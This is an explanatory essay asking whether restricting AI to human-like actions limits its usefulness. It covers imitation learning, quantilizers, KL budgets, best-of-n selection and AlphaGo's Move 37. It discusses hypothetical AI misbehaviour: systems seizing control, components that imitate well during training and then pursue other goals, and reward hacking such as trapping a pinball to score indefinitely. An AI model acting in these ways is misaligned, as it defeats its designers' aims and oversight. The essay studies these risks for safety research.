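# Whether the most valuable uses of AI require actions no human would take

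## The question and why it matters

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety want to limit advanced systems to actions that a human might have taken in the same situation. Such a system would share many human weaknesses, and its designers would have less reason to fear plans that nobody foresaw. Researchers disagree about how much the limit would reduce the systems' usefulness. People want advanced AI largely for things that humans have not managed to do, such as curing diseases that still resist treatment, and a system limited to human-like actions might be unable to do them.

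### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a person would do. The training data record situations and what a person did in each. For a language model, which produces text one small piece at a time, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the procedure for a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. The network receives a recorded situation and returns a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the action the person took. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The human demonstrators also have a policy, and the closer the network's policy is to theirs, the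 better the imitation.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The system acts, the environment or a grader returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. Nothing in the procedure refers to what a person would have done. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess and Go this way and found strategies new to both games. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind program for mathematics, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

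In practice developers combine the two methods. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), developers of the leading language models of the time first trained a model purely to predict text, which gave them a base policy, and then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying far from that base. The paper's title informally states the penalty's purpose.

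### Why keep AI to what a human might do

The case for the limit begins with a weakness of reinforcement learning. Designers choose a numerical reward to represent what they want, but the reward can fail to match it. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a rare mismatch can produce very bad outcomes, in theory and in practice. If the system is capable enough, the outcome might be catastrophic, because control over people and resources helps with almost any long-term goal.

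Imitation learning aims to make an AI act like a human, and Cohen and Hutter base a short argument on this aim in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation on both counts, and anyone could tell it from a person. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate well, so they will probably not do this. The conclusion covers only extinction. A faithful imitator might still copy the frauds, blunders and cruelties that people regularly commit.

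Most of the paper answers objections, most of which describe some component inside the imitator acquiring its own aims and taking over. For example, David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description of behavior than "achieve this goal as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the first and plan far more ruthlessly than any person. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like optimal planning of this extreme kind, and that a learner clever enough to take over the world would almost certainly notice the difference.

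Cohen and Hutter have more trouble with the objection that a component might imitate people well during training only in order to pursue other goals afterwards. They adapt this objection from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on reinforcement learning. They answer that such a component would not make the imitation more accurate, so training would tend to gradually remove it. They do not call this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

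The first premise is also open to question. No human has seized control of the world, but perhaps only because no human has been able to. Nobody has seen what a person would do after suddenly gaining the means to dominate everyone else, and it is easy to think of people who would have used them. If inability is the reason, a faithful imitator is safe mainly because it is about as weak as the people it copies, and the argument gives less assurance as the system gets stronger.

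Limiting an AI to actions a human would take could also limit what it can achieve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would take a system beyond the ability of the people it imitates. The paper recommends asking a model to predict what people would write under hypothetical conditions, such as a future with better scientists. This could yield work beyond the ability of anyone whose writing the model has seen, but not beyond that of every conceivable human. Cohen and colleagues propose a looser limit, which permits reinforcement learning that stays near a human policy. They list as one of its limitations that a penalty against "radically inhuman behavior" could hold back superhuman intelligence.

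### What people want from advanced AI

How much such a ceiling matters depends on what the system is for. In 2016, Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system could qualify without having every human ability, for instance by automating research. A product that earns a great deal of money, or even reorganizes one industry, falls well short of the definition. Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. The term remains in use, and Open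 Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that the funder's whole AI program would be called "Navigating Transformative AI".

The dispute over restricted systems is mainly about three uses of AI. The first is novel science. Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to design and run their own experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science, and they think the resulting faster discovery may be AI's most transformative effect. The second is superhuman strategy, meaning plans and decisions better than those of the best human experts. So far AI has achieved this mostly in games, but it could extend to logistics, business or government. The third is automated alignment research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and many researchers hope AI will do much of the work of solving it.

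A safe system that can do none of this would have little influence on what happens. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the example of a proposal to do nothing, which cannot itself cause a catastrophe but leaves the world as exposed to one as before. Hubinger therefore judges each proposal on its competitiveness with unrestricted systems as well as its safety, and divides competitiveness into two kinds. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

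A proposal can do well on performance and badly on training. In 2019 Cohen raised a question about performance in the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, asking whether enough imitations of humans could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, given that they could run much faster than people and in very large numbers. Much of the discussion under the post was about training. One commenter argued that an imitator has to learn people in full detail, including error patterns irrelevant to the task, whereas reinforcement learning models people only as closely as the task requires, so developers might have a dangerous system well before a safe imitation. Cohen answered that the two should be about equally hard, because any system with a good model of the world needs a good model of the people in it, but granted that reinforcement learning can manage with a much less detailed model of people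 for a task like chess.

### The two positions

Those who think a restricted system would be enough argue that hard problems break down into parts a human could handle. A system that works through very many of these parts, quickly and in a good order, could then reach results no person has reached.

Some people think the most valuable results from AI depend on steps that people would not take, or would not recognize as good if they saw them. On this view, a system limited to human-like steps would miss those results however fast it ran.

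Hubinger describes both possibilities when discussing imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that same model. The scheme performs well enough if people can always divide a task they cannot do into easier ones, but it fails if the important tasks need flashes of insight that no group of cooperating humans could reproduce.

Silver and Sutton are close to the second position, though they argue against relying on imitation alone, not against every kind of restricted system. They want AI to learn mainly from its own experience and expect it to find "strategies that might never occur to a human". They accept that learning this way will increase certain safety risks, and that systems that no longer think in human ways may be harder to interpret.

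Investors have now put large sums behind this view. David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gives its valuation as $5 billion. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect much from such models.

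### New results and new steps

In this dispute, it is easy to confuse the claim that no human has achieved a certain result with the claim that no human would take a certain step.

Suppose a driver delivers parcels to a few dozen addresses by a shorter route than anyone has ever driven. The result is new, but at each junction the driver turned left, turned right or went straight on, as other drivers do there every day. Suppose another driver reaches an address that people visit all the time, but does so by reversing the whole way down a highway, which hardly anyone would do.

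A trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of actions and observations, can be so rare that no human will ever produce it by chance, even though no single action in it is rare. Suppose that at each of forty junctions drivers are equally likely to take any of three roads. Every turn has a probability of one in three, but any particular complete route has a probability of one in 3<sup>40</sup>, or about one in twelve billion billion.

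The difficult cases are in between. The shortest route might begin with a turn away from every address on the list, which one driver in several thousand would choose. Whether that turn is human-like depends on how rare a choice can be and still count as human-like. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. Human experts would almost never have chosen it.

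A commenter on the forum LessWrong drew the same distinction in response to the paper by Cohen and colleagues. The commenter wrote that one might reasonably reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if some of the steps made no sense as things one might do oneself, and saw a lot of room for AI to reach "'normal' ends via 'abnormal' means". That may be right, but it doesn't show that the abnormal means are necessary.

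Silver and Sutton write that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond the current boundaries of human understanding, and that existing human data cannot capture them. This is true of results almost by definition, since a theorem already in the data would not be new. But every line of a new theorem's proof could still be one that a mathematician would write. To find out whether that is so, one has to look at the steps that led to actual discoveries.

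The distinction between single steps and whole outcomes also complicates the safety argument. "No human has seized control of the world" is a statement about an outcome. If ordinary steps can add up to an unprecedented cure, they can presumably add up to an unprecedented disaster, and a limit on single steps would not exclude it. A limit on whole outcomes might. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the human demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. This theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it covers both a seizure of power and the discovery of a cure that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to find.

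## How a limit to human-like behavior is defined, and what it rules out

A rule that limits an AI system to actions a human might take can be defined mathematically in several ways, some of which exclude far more than others. All of them use the probability of each action under the human policy. The loosest form allows any action whose probability is above zero. Tighter forms limit how much more often the system may take an action than a person would.

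### Strict support and minimum probability

The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. Under a strict support limit, the system never takes an action that humans never take. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states the limit this way for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behavior without testing actions itself. Researchers in that field use the limit mainly for accuracy rather than safety, because their systems often greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. The mathematics is the same whatever the reason for the limit.

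The system may choose freely within the support, so it may take an action every time even if only one person in a billion would take it. Strict support excludes very little in practice. It is hard to name a physically possible action that no person would ever take, and a typical language model gives every possible next piece of text a nonzero probability.

An obvious fix is to require a minimum probability. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the allowed actions as those that the recorded policy takes with a probability above a small threshold, ε. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same definition and lets the system pick the best action above the threshold. Because probabilities add up to one, fewer than 1/ε actions can be allowed. With a threshold of one in a thousand,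 a system planning a delivery route could not begin with a turn that only one driver in several thousand would choose, even if that turn led to the shortest route.

The threshold also makes the limit abrupt. The system may take an action every time if people take it slightly more often than the threshold, but may not take it at all if they take it slightly less often.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A third form lets the system take any action at most 1/q times as often as a person would, where q is a number between zero and one, and so avoids a sharp cutoff. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known system of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that simply maximizes a score.

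A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. The fraction is a share of human behavior, so an action people take often fills more of it than one they rarely take. Suppose doctors facing a difficult case choose among four treatments with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the rarest treatment scores highest, followed by the second rarest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may multiply each probability by at most ten. It therefore picks the rarest treatment half the time, which is the most the limit allows, and the second rarest the other half.

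*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition of a quantilizer. Each action scoring above a cutoff gets the probability that a person would take it, divided by q. The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, and all others get none. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates people exactly. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best-scoring action that people ever take, as a maximizer under strict support would.

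The quantilizer is attractive because it limits expected harm even when its designers don't know what the harms are. Suppose each action does some amount of harm, possibly zero, that the score leaves out. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the human to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the human's. Picking from the best tenth of human actions does at most ten times the human's expected harm, and picking from the best hundredth does at most a hundred times.

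Taylor also proved that no other strategy with an equally strong guarantee does better on the score. In the worst case, the harm lies in the action the system favors most compared with people, so the best strategy is to favor all the high-scoring actions equally. A system that might take an action people never take has no guarantee, because human behavior gives no evidence about that action's harm.

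The guarantee assumes that the score leaves out harms but not large benefits. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee holds if there is a limit to how large the omitted benefits can be. If there is no limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee. People's overall record might then be acceptable only because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones.

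Carey also tried quantilizers on three small control tasks, each with a score that did not quite match the real aim. In a pinball video game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Systems that maximized the score exploited such flaws in all three tasks and did worse on the real aim than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at controlling a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory offers a guarantee. Carey notes that the systems tested only approximated a quantilizer, because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand human demonstrations and not from the human policy itself.

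### The KL budget

The fourth form limits an average instead of a maximum. For each thing the system might do, divide the system's probability by the human probability and take the logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the system does each thing:

KL(system, human) = Σ P<sub>system</sub>(a) × ln [P<sub>system</sub>(a) / P<sub>human</sub>(a)]

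KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If an AI always does something that people do half the time, its divergence from human behavior is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it has any chance of doing something that people never do, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules out such actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives this as a reason to prefer KL to other measures of distance.

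An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln(1/q). But a small KL divergence does not imply a small maximum ratio. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of doing something that people do with probability 10<sup>-100</sup>, and otherwise acts like a person. It does this 10<sup>98</sup> times as often as people do, but its KL divergence is only about 2.2 nats.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a measure that tracks such cases, called the coverage profile. It is the share of a policy's responses that are at least N times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. If the share is small, a system can do nearly as well as that policy by drawing about N responses from the base policy and keeping the best.

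Instead of a fixed budget, language model developers often use a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) restates a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by e<sup>R/β</sup>, where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response can become more than e<sup>1/β</sup> times likelier, so the penalty has the same effect as a ratio limit. With β = 0.1, the maximum is about 22,000. If rewards have no maximum, or add up over a long task, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Real training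 seldom reaches the formula's optimum, and not all developers include an explicit penalty. Even so, Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that the trained policy typically stays close to its starting point.

Han and colleagues put several of these limits into one formula. The system's probability for an action is proportional to e<sup>Q/α</sup> times the human probability raised to some power, where Q is the action's estimated value and α is a constant. A power of zero gives strict support, a power of one gives the KL penalty, and higher powers bring the system closer to imitation. Suppose nearly everyone takes action B and one person in 10,000 takes action A. The system chooses A as often as B when A's estimated value is equal to B's at power zero, 9.2α higher at power one, and 18.4α higher at power two.

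### What the limit does to unlikely feats

How much can a system achieve under such a limit? Take some feat, such as finding a cure for a certain disease, and list every trajectory that would count as success. Suppose the limit prevents the system from making any trajectory more than 1/q times likelier than it is under the human policy. Adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories on the list gives

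P(success) ≤ P<sub>human</sub>(success) / q

No probability can exceed one, so if the system is to succeed reliably, q can be no larger than the human chance of success.

Suppose a person with the same time and tools would have one chance in a million of achieving some feat. With q = 0.01, the system's chance is at most one in ten thousand. With q = 10<sup>-6</sup>, the system can succeed every time, but the bound on its expected harm is a million times the human's. If a person would cause some disaster with a probability of one in a trillion, the system's probability is at most one in a million, which may be acceptable. If a person would cause it with a probability of one in ten million, the system's probability could be as high as one in ten. If the disaster is as likely as the feat, the limit gives no assurance against it.

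In the worst case, designers using a ratio limit can get the feat without the disaster only when people are much more likely to achieve the feat than to cause the disaster. The risk of disaster rises by the full factor the limit allows only if disasters are concentrated among the trajectories that the score favors, which is probably not true of many projects. But designers adopt such a limit because they are unsure what the score favors.

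Achieving the same feat every time requires a minimum KL divergence from the base policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a procedure that draws responses from the base policy until one passes a test. If each response passes with probability w, the procedure needs 1/w attempts on average, and its KL divergence from the base policy is exactly ln(1/w). For a one-in-a-million feat, that means a million attempts and about 13.8 nats. No policy that always succeeds can have a lower divergence, because this procedure removes the failures and keeps the relative probabilities of the successes the same. It is also a quantilizer, with q equal to w.

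A KL budget of 13.8 nats gives much weaker protection than a ratio limit with q = 10<sup>-6</sup>, although both are just loose enough to let the system achieve the feat with certainty. For the disaster that people cause once in a trillion times, the ratio limit keeps the probability at or below one in a million, whereas the KL budget allows a probability slightly above one half. The KL budget limits only an average over outcomes, so the system can use all of it on a single very unlikely outcome.

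Developers more often use best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers had long given its KL divergence as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 1.4 nats for n = 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when each response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one.

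Best-of-n selection makes any response at most n times as likely, so it satisfies a ratio limit with q = 1/n. If a single attempt at a feat has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the score can be used to identify a success, then choosing the best of ten attempts succeeds about once in 100,000 times, and choosing the best of a million succeeds about 63% of the time.

### Limits on each step and limits on the whole plan

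Designers can also apply these limits to each step separately instead of to the whole plan. This allows far more under every form except strict support, because the allowance for each step compounds. Strict support allows the same plans either way. If people might take every step in a plan, the plan's probability is a product of numbers above zero, so it is also above zero, though it may be extremely small.

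| Limit on each step | What 100 such steps can add up to |
|---|---|
| The step has some probability under the human policy | Any plan with some probability under the human policy |
| The step has a human probability above 1% | A plan with a human probability barely above 10<sup>-200</sup> |
| The step is drawn from the best 1% of human actions (q = 0.01) | A plan up to 10<sup>200</sup> times likelier than under the human policy |
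| The step is the best of ten human attempts (at most 1.4 nats) | A KL divergence of up to 140 nats |

On the delivery route with forty junctions, a system that always takes the right road is only three times as likely as an ordinary driver to choose correctly at any one junction, but 3<sup>40</sup> times as likely to complete the right route.

The last line of the table uses a theorem by Beirami and colleagues. They prove that for block-by-block selection, the KL divergence is at most the best-of-n bound for one selection times the expected number of blocks. A divergence of 140 nats is enough to make certain an event that has a probability of about 10<sup>-61</sup> under the human policy. By contrast, picking the best of ten complete plans produces a divergence of at most 1.4 nats, however long the plans are. Selecting at each step requires a score that reflects how unfinished plans are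 likely to turn out, because otherwise the chosen steps may not lead to a good outcome.

The harm guarantee deteriorates at the same rate. If each step may be a hundred times as likely as it would be for a human, then after a hundred steps the bound on harm that depends on the whole sequence is 10<sup>200</sup> times the human level, which is too high to be useful. MIRI's announcement mentioned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to choose among whole policies instead of single actions, as Carey did in the control tasks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this approach for problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them, where an unknown penalty stands in for the unknown harm. A computer can find the best such policy in a reasonable time, so in these simple problems choosing among whole policies this way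 is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

For the same reason, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* advises developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token (a small piece of text). An average of 0.1 nats per token looks modest, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 1,000 nats. A limit on the total is much tighter, though the system can still use it unevenly. With a limit of 13.8 nats over a hundred steps, it could use 8.5 on one choice that only one person in 5,000 would make, and act almost exactly like a person the rest of the time.

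### Asking for the unlikely

A forum commenter objected that quantilizers are fine for stacking blocks but not for tasks outside the normal range of human performance, such as curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. The commenter argued that designers who want the system to do something unlikely cannot also restrict it to likely things.

For a limit on whole trajectories, this objection follows from the central bound. If people would almost never produce the cure, a system that isn't allowed to make any trajectory much more likely than people do will almost never produce it either. A total KL budget well below ln(1/P<sub>human</sub>(success)) has the same effect, though somewhat more gradually. With 6.2 nats, for instance, a system could achieve a one-in-a-million feat half the time. The designers can loosen either limit enough to allow the feat, but doing so also weakens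 the protection against disasters.

The objection does not work against strict support, which allows any trajectory that people have some chance of producing. Nor does it work against limits on single steps, since a hundred likely steps can make up an extremely unlikely plan. The commenter accepted this second point, adding that a chain of a hundred actions, each at the 99th percentile of human behavior, soon goes well beyond anything people do, and that the quantilizer's guarantee then no longer holds. So a system limited only step by step may well be able to find the cure, but it lacks a proof of safety, and its designers would need some other reason to trust it.

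### What counts as one action

The effect of a limit on single actions depends on what counts as an action, which might be a keystroke, a sentence or a whole project. Suppose a mathematical proof takes 10,000 keystrokes, in a hundred sentences of a hundred keystrokes each, and the limit allows the system to be at most twice as likely as a person to take any action. If an action is a project, the system can be at most twice as likely as a person to produce the proof. If an action is a sentence, it can be up to about 10<sup>30</sup> times as likely, and if an action is a keystroke, up to about 10<sup>3010</sup> times. The same limit therefore hardly permits any improvement on people when applied to whole projects, but hardly restricts the system when applied to keystrokes.

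A limit on the whole trajectory avoids this problem if it is a ratio or a KL budget. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it doesn't depend on how the text is divided.

With a minimum probability, long actions cause the opposite problem. If each word on a 500-word page had a probability of one half, given the words before it, the page would have a probability of about one in 10<sup>150</sup>. A rule against pages with a probability below one in a million would forbid practically every page anyone has ever written. Designers could instead group pages that express the same idea and apply the threshold to the idea. For example, one chemist in a thousand might suggest testing a certain compound, even though every particular wording of the suggestion is extremely improbable. But then somebody has to decide which pages express the same idea, and token probabilities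 are a poor guide. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that the variety in a model's individual tokens does not show how varied its strategies are.

### Whose behavior counts

The chance that a human would succeed also depends on which humans are considered. Suppose only one researcher in 10,000 has the background to see that a certain experiment is worth doing, and that researcher would always do it. The experiment then has a probability of one under that researcher's policy, but one in 10,000 for a researcher picked at random. Measured against the randomly picked researcher, a system that always did the experiment would use 9.2 nats of its limit.

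A system that copies the best of 10,000 experts through an entire project also diverges from the base policy by at most 9.2 nats, provided the base policy picks one expert at random and keeps to that person. After a few of the expert's characteristic actions, the base policy predicts that the same expert will continue. If the base policy instead picks a new expert at every step, the divergence grows each time the system copies an action that few other experts would take.

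A base policy that describes a single person can be too narrow. A model that predicts that person very well will often give one action a probability close to one, and the limit then leaves almost no room for a better action. In forum discussions of quantilizers, one suggested remedy was to vary the circumstances slightly, such as the order in which the person sees the options, and to count everything the person would do in any version. Each variation widens the range of actions, but some might also make the decisions worse.

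At the other extreme, the reference could be all of humanity over a century. If a million researchers each make one attempt a year, they make a hundred million attempts, and a feat with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt happens about a hundred times, so it isn't unusual by this standard. But the larger reference also includes more accidents and more malice. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would have nearly a 10% chance of happening at least once. The extra attempts multiply the expected number of successes and disasters by the same factor, but discovering the same cure a hundredth time adds little, while even a single disaster may be unacceptable.

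The human chance of success is unknown for something nobody has done. If a hundred million independent attempts have failed, the chance per attempt is probably below three in a hundred million, but it could be lower by any amount. So the designers would not know how small q has to be, or whether a limit that loose still protects against anything.

### Situations no human has met

Every form of the limit refers to what a person would do in the system's situation. Where people have been in that situation, designers can estimate this from records, but the records may miss rare actions. If people take an action once in a million times, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears in 100,000 observations. Chen and colleagues use a case like this to show that the standard method of fitting a model, which picks the probabilities that make the records most likely, can give a rare action a probability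 of exactly zero. A system restricted to actions with a probability above zero in such a model could never take that action, though people do. If the designers instead give every unseen action a small probability, they also allow actions that no person would take. A learned imitation can leave loopholes of this kind in a KL budget.

More training does not necessarily help with rare actions. Chen and colleagues found that as a model trained on a graph-reasoning task, its average divergence from the source of its training data fell steadily, but its coverage of rare good responses sometimes got worse. Designers who looked only at the average would have thought the imitation was still improving.

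There are no records of what people do in new situations, and a system limited step by step creates new situations as it works. After a hundred steps, each from the best 1% of human actions, it may have a history that a person would produce once in 10<sup>200</sup> attempts. It then has to use more ordinary histories to guess what a person would do next. It can ask a human for help when its guess is too uncertain, but it has to wait for the answer.

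The question of what a human would do sometimes has no single answer. Suppose a new instrument fills a screen with a billion measurements. A person with one minute would read the summary at the top, while a person with ten years and a team of programmers would build software to analyze the data and might discover something. Both are humans in the same situation, so the designers have to choose which of them the system may resemble.

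## How AlphaGo found a move humans would almost never play

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. On the 37th move of the second game it placed a stone five lines from the edge of the board. The commentators were astonished, and Lee took 15 minutes to reply. After the match Google reported that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move.

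People often cite AlphaGo's Move 37 as proof that the best actions are ones no person would take. AlphaGo is a good case for testing this claim because one of its parts explicitly modeled human play.

### The parts of the program

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee had larger networks but worked in much the same way.

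The designers first trained a policy network to imitate strong players, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. For any position, this network returns a probability for every legal move. Its most probable move matched the human's move 57% of the time.

They then made a copy of the network and improved it by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. They used it mainly to produce training data for the value network, a second kind of network that estimates from a position who will win. The designers generated 30 million games and took one position from each. Just before that position, they had the program play one move picked at random from all legal moves. The value network therefore learned from many positions that follow moves no strong player would make. For the match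 against Lee, the designers instead trained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself.

Monte Carlo tree search combines these networks. It runs many simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet explored. The program evaluates that position with the value network and also by playing the game out quickly to the end with a much cruder model of human play. It averages the two results and adds the average to the record of every move along the line.

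At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gave it before the search began. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few trials. It shrinks as a move accumulates trials, so the results count more relative to the prior as the search goes on. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

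### From a tiny prior to the move on the board

Suppose a position has only two moves worth considering. One is popular, with a prior of one half, and wins 55% of the time, so its Q is 0.1. The other has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and would win 60% of the time, for a Q of 0.2, but the program hasn't tried it yet. An untried move starts with a Q of zero, the value of an even game. At first every simulation goes to the popular move, and the scores change as follows.

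| Simulations so far | Score of the popular move | Score of the rare move |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.179 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 50,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 |

After about 50,000 simulations, the program tries the rare move. If the result is close to the move's true value, the move's score jumps to about 0.26, and the program tries it again in the next simulation. Its bonus then shrinks, but its Q of 0.2 keeps it ahead. After roughly 50,000 more simulations, the rare move has had more trials than the popular one, so the program plays it. If the first trial instead gives a Q of −0.1, the program doesn't return to the move until about 660,000 simulations have passed.

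Silver and colleagues report that one processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second, so a machine with 48 processors could run 50,000 simulations in roughly a second. The number of simulations needed rises steeply for rarer moves. If the move in the example had a prior of 1 in 100,000, the search would first try it only after about four million simulations. A search of fixed length therefore has a rough minimum prior below which it won't try a move, and this minimum falls as the search gets longer.

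In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) asks whether AlphaGo might never have examined the move. AlphaGo's selection rule guarantees that any legal move with a prior above zero will eventually be tried, because its bonus keeps growing until then, but the game clock might run out first. Bailey also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, and so from self-play, because the quick playouts imitated people. This is likely but not certain, because the playouts counted for half of each evaluation, and even a crude imitation of human play can show that a position is good once someone has reached it.

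The real numbers are uncertain because they depend on how the program adjusts the human probabilities before the search uses them. It does this with a setting called the softmax temperature, here 0.67. Under the usual convention, a temperature below one makes unlikely moves even less likely. Move 37 would then have had a prior of around one in a million, and the search in the example would need tens or hundreds of millions of simulations to reach it. But the notation in the paper suggests raising each probability to the power 0.67, which makes unlikely moves more likely. The prior would then be between 1 in 500 and perhaps 1 in 1,500, and the search would first try the move within a few thousand simulations. The second reading fits better with the fact that AlphaGo found the move.

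### Was it a human move?

The prior came from the network trained purely on human games. Silver and colleagues also had a stronger network, improved by self-play, but AlphaGo as a whole played better with the human-trained one. They suggest that people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. If a network gives one move a probability of 99.9%, the others share 0.1%, and under the selection rule the search may never try a move with a prior of one in a million. For the value network, however, training on games by the stronger player worked better.

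So Move 37 was within the human repertoire, but very rare. A model of human players gave it a very low probability, and AlphaGo's evaluation singled it out. People mainly lacked the ability to see that the move was good. With an equally good way of judging moves, one could even have found it by repeatedly sampling from the human model, since 10,000 samples would include it about 63% of the time.

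Lee's play in the fourth game, the only one he won, shows that people sometimes play such moves. According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page about the match, his Move 78 also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. That estimate presumably describes what strong players in general would do, and it poorly predicted Lee's choice at that moment.

The figure for Move 37 also calls for some caution. A network of this type gives every legal move a probability above zero, so a positive number does not prove that anyone would ever play the move. Nobody can check the estimate against records either, because the exact position had probably never occurred before. The network had at least learned that people avoid such moves, since a player choosing at random among the more than 300 legal moves would have picked this one about thirty times as often as the network predicted.

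If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right, a rule forbidding moves with a human probability below 1 in 100,000 would have allowed AlphaGo to play Move 37, but a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would have forbidden it. A quantilizer choosing among single moves could have played it reliably only with q at or below 0.0001. With q = 0.01, it would have played the move at most 1% of the time.

Always playing Move 37 uses ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of a KL budget. That is probably a small part of what a whole game would use, because ordinary moves use the budget too. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, or 75 for each player. If people would have chosen each of AlphaGo's other 74 moves with a probability of one third, those moves would have used about 81 nats in total. A whole-game budget too small for Move 37 would therefore also have been too small for a long run of good but unremarkable moves.

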